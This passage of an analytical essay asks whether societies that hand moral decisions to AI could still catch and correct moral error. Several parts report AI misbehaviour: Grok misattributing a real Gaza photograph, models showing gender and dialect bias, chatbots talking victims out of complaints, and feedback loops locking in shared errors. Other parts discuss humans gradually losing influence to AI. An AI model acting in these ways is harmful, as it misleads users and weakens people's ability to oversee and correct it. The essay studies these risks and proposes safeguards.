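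Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, replies that humans know many things they cannot verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old rather than five minutes old with false signs of age. AIs could presumably have whatever lets people know such things. An AI could therefore have philosophical knowledge, but this argument gives no way to tell which AIs do.

He has two proposals for that. The first, which he calls the escalating ladder, relies on people's ability to recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions, until some AIs were better than the graders. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. He admits that the process might never settle on the truth, because the best possible Kantian and utilitarian could be equally skilled.

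Another weakness is that the ladder depends on who does the first round of grading. If philosophers in Charleston had started it in 1850, they would probably have marked down the case for immediate abolition as bad reasoning, and the AIs they approved would have graded the next round. Errors could also accumulate. If each of ten rounds had a 90% chance of preserving sound standards, and no later round could repair an earlier failure, the chance that the standards survived all ten would be about 35%. Comparing several independent ladders would help, as he suggests, but only to the extent that they were independent.

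The second proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simple theories. Developers would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then put the moral questions to whichever did best. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is arguably the most promising plan, but notes that good moral judgment may depend on starting from the right intuitions, which success in physics would not reveal. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues examined had a similar fault, because it predicted costs accurately but did not reliably identify who was ill.

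He thinks there is about a 60% chance that AIs could, in principle, settle the major moral questions correctly. Even if they can't, he expects them to get closer to the right answers than humans do, and he would accept something like an improved Claude as a decision-maker. This weaker claim is easier to test because people can compare two sets of decisions without knowing the ideal one, much as Robin compared leucotomy patients with untreated ones without knowing how to cure either group. They would still have to agree on which outcome to measure, which for Robin was discharge from hospital.

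## Which mechanisms would survive routine deference to AI

Robin judged lobotomy by whether patients were discharged from hospital, and other doctors were free to object that this was the wrong measure. In a society that routinely left moral decisions to AI, the same system might make a decision, choose how to measure its success and rule on complaints about it. Nobody has observed such a society, so any claim about how well it would correct its errors is an inference from the partial evidence of history, experiments and tests of current models.

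### Three degrees of deference

A local council might have to decide whether a frail and forgetful woman of 84 may stay in her own home. In the mildest form of deference, an AI system advises a social worker, who makes the decision. In a stronger form, the AI decides, and the woman can appeal to a human panel. In the strongest form, the AI also judges the appeal, perhaps through a second copy of the same model.

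Suppose a council is too ready to move people into care homes against their will, and that doctors, officials and most families approve because care homes are safer. To expose this as a wrong, someone would have to notice a sign of it, bring it to people who can act, and give them a reason to do so.

People can start treating advice as the decision without ever choosing to. The doctors who used the hospital risk score had the final say, but they enrolled almost the same mix of patients as the score alone would have produced. A social worker's signature on a decision is therefore weak evidence that the social worker made it.

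### Atrocity: who calls it one

Atrocities would still happen under routine deference to AI, and people would still film them, but deference could change who decides how to interpret them. The jury in the *Zong* case treated a mass drowning as an insurance dispute, and an AI trained on the law reports of 1783 would probably have done the same. Granville Sharp called it murder, and his charge reached clergymen and Quakers who agreed with him. Someone could still make such a charge and find support under all three degrees of deference, provided that the audience doesn't rely on the same AI to judge it.

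Fabricated images also make real evidence easier to deny. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can more plausibly call a real recording fake, an advantage that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024) tested this in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who learned of real politicians' scandals and then saw invented responses from those politicians. Politicians who falsely claimed that a story was misinformation kept more support than those who apologized or stayed silent. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video. The surveys took place before convincing AI video was cheap and common, so the result for video may not last.

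AI systems can also discredit a real image when people ask them to check it. In August 2025 the news agency AFP published a photograph of Mariam Dawwas, a starving nine-year-old girl in Gaza. When users asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, where the picture came from, it said the picture showed a child in Yemen in 2018. A French member of parliament who had posted the photograph was accused of spreading disinformation. AFP could correct the error because it knew who had taken the picture and where.

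The *Brookes* diagram suggests how images might still persuade people to some extent. Readers could trust it because it used measurements taken for the government, even though nobody mistook it for a direct record of a voyage. If pictures no longer prove anything by themselves, viewers will have to rely on whoever vouches for them, and people without credibility will find it harder to get their pictures believed. Many wrongs also can't be photographed. For example, if the council moves an old woman out of her house, a picture of her afterwards shows a clean room and a kind nurse, but not the loss of her home.

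### Testimony: help with writing, trouble with reading

The old woman could still say that she wants to go home, and AI could help her say it well. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin examined more than a million complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, and found that complaints apparently written with AI were more likely to win some relief from the company. Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, and people who use chatbots may differ from those who don't, though the researchers tried to correct for this and found supporting evidence in an experiment. Mary Prince needed Thomas Pringle and Susanna Strickland to get her story into print, and a chatbot could give many more people that kind of help.

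But the same technology is also used to read complaints. Sam Rickman (2025), a researcher at the London School of Economics, took care records of 617 older people from an English council and created versions that differed only in the person's gender. AI models then summarized them. Google's Gemma model described men's health problems more directly and more often than women's. From the same notes, it might describe a man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and a woman as independent despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. An official reading one summary at a time could not have noticed the bias, because it appeared only when Rickman compared pairs.

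The way people speak can also count against them. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked language models to sentence an imaginary murderer, giving them only something he had said. The models chose the death penalty in about 28% of cases when he spoke African American English and 23% when he spoke standard American English. Those models are now old, and no court was using them this way. Still, the result is close enough to testimonial injustice to make using AI to sort complaints risky. A chatbot that rewrote the man's words in standard English might protect him, but it would also remove his own way of speaking, as Pringle's editing did to Prince's.

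AI help with writing complaints may also make agencies more likely to use AI to filter them. If every complaint is fluent and takes two minutes to produce, an agency will receive more than its staff can read and will have a good reason to let AI sort them. This prediction follows from incentives that already exist.

The most worrying case is a victim who asks an AI whether she has grounds for complaint. In the Hong Kong experiment, people judged an act less wrong after a chatbot had played it down, and still did so two weeks later. A woman who is told that the council acted reasonably may decide that she is being selfish and never complain. Or the chatbot may give her a term for what happened, as earlier victims gained the term "sexual harassment". The outcome depends on whether the chatbot's answer repeats the council's error, so even the mildest deference can stop a victim from testifying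 before anyone has the chance to filter what she says.

People who hear appeals can correct for bad summaries by reading the original account or meeting the woman who gave it. If a copy of the same model judges the appeal instead, her account goes back to a system that has already rated it unconvincing.

### Protest: who still needs the protesters

Samuel Sharpe's strike threatened Jamaica's planters because they could not cut cane without the people he asked to stop work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that most of people's influence over large institutions comes from being needed by them. People exert influence most visibly through voting and boycotts, but governments also need them to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. Even a dictatorship needs guards who will obey. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and tend to listen to them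 less.

If AI does most of the work, taxes will come mainly from AI profits, so the government will lose less by ignoring its citizens. Police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might obey it. With good enough surveillance, the state might stop a protest before it began. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to cause these changes even if no AI plots against anyone, because companies and states that insist on keeping people in charge will lose ground to those that do not.

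Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and the culture may not keep one another in check, because influence between them can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to sway both laws and public attitudes. One check can also weaken another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living, but the state would no longer depend on them.

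The paper is about whether institutions give people what they want, and it expressly leaves aside whether they are just. Applying it to moral error takes an extra step, which slavery complicates because the planters' need for labour gave enslaved people some power but was also the reason for enslaving them. Sterilization and lobotomy fit the argument better. Hardly anyone depended on the work of asylum patients or of women classed as feeble-minded, so these groups had almost nothing to withhold. Their position before 1960 may be the closest historical example of what Kulveit and colleagues fear for everyone.

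Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind treat people as onlookers. He says these accounts include the feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it. He argues that people who expect to lose their jobs or independence will organize, as some already have, citing the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–12, and the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in their 2023 strike. He also thinks that the United States, the European Union and China are likely to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so a uniform worldwide slide is improbable.

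He is surely right that there would be resistance, but his examples don't show that it would work. The Luddites had little lasting effect, as he more or less concedes. The Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI while the studios still needed writers, which is what Kulveit and colleagues would predict. The differences between countries are a better objection. A society that kept people in charge would give critics elsewhere a point of comparison and perhaps a refuge, as Britain did for Frederick Douglass. Neither paper can settle whether such a society could survive the competition, since both rely on argument and historical analogy.

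Protesters also need an audience that is still willing to think about right and wrong. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, argue that moral progress has come from hard struggles in which a minority persuaded a majority through reasoning, example and self-sacrifice. Someone who gets her moral judgments from a machine is harder for such a minority to persuade. The machine will probably reflect prevailing norms, because people prefer systems that agree with them and companies want customers. Machine advice can also make people more comfortable acting against their professed values, because they can cite the advice as approval.

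Engineers could instead build in more progressive values. Kenward and Sinclair reply that no engineer has the authority to pick those values for everyone, and that people would resent a machine that claimed to be morally superior. The first objection is strong, but the second looks weaker now, since participants in the British advice experiment changed their views about as much on an AI's advice as on a philosopher's. Still, although a machine can give reasons for freeing slaves, it can't be hanged for the cause, as Sharpe was, so it can't do everything that movements have done.

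### Outcome data: facts, endpoints and patterns

Researchers could still catch an AI system's factual errors, because deferring to it doesn't change whether its predictions match the records. If the council's AI predicts that a thousand people will fall at home and only two hundred do, anyone with the records can show that it was wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the hospital score in much the same way.

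A bad choice of endpoint is much harder to catch. Suppose that moving 1,000 people into care prevents 40 serious falls a year, but 600 of those people wanted to stay at home. A system that counts only falls will report a success, and more data will just make the report more precise. Someone has to point out that the wishes of the 600 should count too. If the same AI makes the decisions, picks the endpoint and audits the results, the figures won't prompt anyone to do so. With lobotomy, at least some psychiatrists could look at the patients and object.

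AI could also make outcome data much better at exposing wrongs, by finding patterns that no single victim could see from their own experience. Rob Voigt and colleagues (2017) used software to rate how respectfully police officers in Oakland, California, spoke during 981 traffic stops recorded by body cameras. Officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers than to white ones, even after the researchers controlled for factors such as the reason for the stop. In Chicago, the journalist Trina Reynolds-Tyler and her colleagues had volunteers label some police complaints and then trained software to search thousands of others. They found 54 complaints from 2011 to 2015 about how officers had handled missing-person cases.

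Software could now do in days much of the work that campaigners did to collect complaints in the Horizon and Robodebt cases, if the people running it have the records and want to look. In both American projects, people outside the police decided what to look for. A council using AI to search its own complaints might look for reports of rude staff without counting how many people had begged to go home.

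The table shows how each mechanism would fare under each degree of deference. Its entries are inferences from the historical cases and the evidence above, and nobody has tested them directly.

| Mechanism | AI advises | AI decides, people hear appeals | AI decides and judges complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible atrocity | Works, though real images are easier to deny | Works if someone outside the system calls it wrong | Works only through people who don't take their view of events from the AI |
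| Testimony | Often easier to write, unless the AI talks the victim out of complaining | Works if the panel reads the original account | Mostly fails when the judge shares the error |
| Protest | Works much as now | Works while officials need cooperation | Works only while whoever controls the system needs cooperation |
| Outcome data | Catch factual errors, and bad endpoints if people question them | Same, if outsiders can get the records | Catch factual errors, but rarely a bad endpoint |

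### Five judges who make the same mistake

The worst entries in the table are in the last column because the judge of a complaint there is likely to make the same mistake as the system that caused it, and having several judges helps only if they make different mistakes.

If five judges each get one moral question in five wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong about the same question is one in 3,125. A majority will be wrong in about 6% of cases, but in more than 99% of those cases at least one judge will disagree. If the five are replaced with copies of one judge, each is still wrong one time in five, so testing each one's accuracy would show no change. But the copies all make the same errors, so all five are wrong together one time in five and none of them dissents.

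Even occasional copying makes it much more likely that all the judges are wrong together. Suppose the five judges think independently in nine cases out of ten and all copy one opinion in the tenth. All five are then wrong in about one case in 49, more than sixty times as often as when they were fully independent.

Current AI models fall between the two extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% that random guessing would produce. For 349 models on a second set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so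 variety may shrink as models improve.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, each using a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen interviewees at random, about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, but an applicant whom the models misjudged had little chance of finding an employer who judged her differently.

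More recent models show the same tendency on legal questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. At least one model was right on 98%, so on about 14% of the questions the majority was wrong even though at least one model had the right answer.

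Some of this agreement may have innocent causes. Certain wrong answers are plausible and might mislead people just as often, but neither study gave the questions to a human comparison group. A few questions were also unfair, including two of the hardest in the Colombian test, which depended on a document the models had not seen.

Moral questions have no answer key, so researchers can measure agreement on them but not shared error. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, the leading models agreed with each other slightly more often than the people who labelled the cases did, and the gap was larger for the reasons they gave. Those reasons came from a list of ten principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises, that could explain why an act was wrong. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, the overlap was 0.69 among the leading models and 0.42 among the people. Shared training goals could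 be one cause. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* suggests, for example, that models give loyalty little weight because it often conflicts with honesty, which companies train for directly.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found a similar narrowness in models' responses to 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models' ten most common values made up 82% of their value mentions, while people's top ten made up 35%. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and under 6% of people's. The models matched human verdicts well when nearly everyone on the forum agreed, but poorly when opinion was divided.

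When a model gives everyday advice, agreement with a near-unanimous public is usually a good sign, but it is a bad one when the public shares an entrenched moral error. A model that matched educated opinion in 1927 would have approved of sterilizing Carrie Buck. Today's models might do better, because they were trained on arguments from many periods and countries, including those of dissenters. We can't tell from the forum results, because nobody knows which of the forum's near-unanimous verdicts are mistaken.

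### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people who use AI models could reinforce shared errors instead of correcting them. Someone tells a chatbot what she believes, and the company trains the next version on conversations like hers. The new version repeats her belief to her, and she takes it as a second opinion. She becomes more confident, although she has learned nothing new, and the company then trains on her more confident statements.

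Their mathematical model has *N* − 1 people and one AI, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. In each round everyone takes a fresh but imprecise measurement, tells the AI what they now believe, and hears its summary of what the group believes. Let *a* be the weight the AI gives to what people tell it, and *b* the weight people give to what it tells them, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. The group fails to reach the truth if

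(*N* − 1) × *a* × *b* > 1

With 100 people, the two weights need only be a little over 0.1 each to cross the threshold. Above it, the confidence that people and AI pass back and forth multiplies each round, while real evidence accumulates only one measurement at a time. New measurements soon have almost no effect, and the group keeps whatever estimate it formed early on.

The theorem proves only that the group will almost certainly not settle on exactly the right number; its answer could still be close. If a hundred people start with independent errors, their early average could be quite good. But people in one society often start with the same moral error, and averaging does not remove it.

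Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation with 100 AI agents standing in for people. Each agent held an opinion on a debatable topic, such as whether population decline is good for the young, and repeatedly consulted an AI authority that based its views on the agents' opinions. On all four topics, the agents' opinions ended up clustered near one end of the range. But the simulation introduced no new evidence, and AI agents told to trust an authority may be much more compliant than people.

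The real-world evidence comes from about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas about morality, politics and religion were in the users' own messages. Variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using the older GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one, which fits the hypothesis. Qiu and colleagues then followed the heaviest users individually, and all six versions of this analysis estimated a loss of variety. Only two of the six results were statistically significant, and the result of the main version was not.

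Other things may have changed on those dates, and what people type into a chatbot is a poor guide to what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and recommend randomized experiments. The feedback loop is plausible, and companies train on users' conversations and ratings. But nobody has shown that it has locked a society into a false belief.

Tiribelli's *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Progress* (2024) lists social conditions that Buchanan and Powell consider necessary for moral progress, including contact with societies that do things differently and a habit of asking for reasons instead of appealing to authority. Tiribelli worries that algorithms weaken the first by sorting people into like-minded groups, though Qiu and colleagues note that research on such echo chambers has produced conflicting results. Chatbots might instead put everyone in one large like-minded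 group. Routine deference to AI would more directly weaken the habit of asking for reasons, since accepting a claim because an AI made it is an appeal to authority.

### Safeguards

Using several models from different companies is the easiest safeguard to try. In the forum study, a panel of different models came slightly closer to the spread of human opinion than any single model did. On average, it misjudged the share of people who found an act acceptable by 22 percentage points, compared with 25 for the best single models. The Colombian result suggests flagging disagreements for a person to review instead of taking a vote among the models. If a person had reviewed every question on which the 15 models disagreed, at most five of the 305 questions could have gone unreviewed with all the models wrong. But that person would have had to review more than 200 questions, about two-thirds of the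 total. A panel of only the best models would flag fewer questions, but it would probably also miss more errors because those models make more similar mistakes.

Researchers can also push models towards a wider range of values. Russo and colleagues prompted models with sets of values drawn from the forum's own comments, and by their measure this brought the models' verdicts 64% closer to people's. The method helps a model represent disagreements people already have, but it would not help with an error that nobody on the forum has noticed.

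Appeals to people have a better but mixed record. Robodebt claimants could win at a tribunal, but the unpublished decisions didn't help anyone else. An appeal therefore exposes a wrong only if other people can read the result and enough successful appeals force a change in the rule. The panel must also form its view before it sees the AI's reasoning. If its members ask the same chatbot for help, the woman is in effect appealing to the system that moved her.

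Protecting people who dissent inside an institution is worth doing but may not be enough. Government lawyers' warnings about Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits failed because they reached only people who preferred not to act on them. Insiders therefore need a legal way to reach a court, a journalist or a parliament. An institution run mostly by AI would also have fewer insiders who might object. If one AI replaced a council's two hundred social workers, only the people who maintain the AI would be left to raise concerns.

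Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track how much influence people still have, for example by measuring AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes. They think people will also need to limit AI's influence and strengthen human control, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping people from losing influence to AI. The measurements would at least show how far a society had moved from taking AI's advice towards letting AI decide.

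Robin's work on lobotomy suggests one further safeguard, though this is an inference and no one seems to have tried it for moral decisions. The council could randomly choose a few districts where social workers decide without ever seeing the AI's recommendations, and ask old people in every district whether they are living where they want to. This would provide a comparison group and keep some social workers practised in judging for themselves. If the AI is the better judge, as Bentham's Bulldog expects it to become, some people in those districts will get worse decisions than they would have got with its help.
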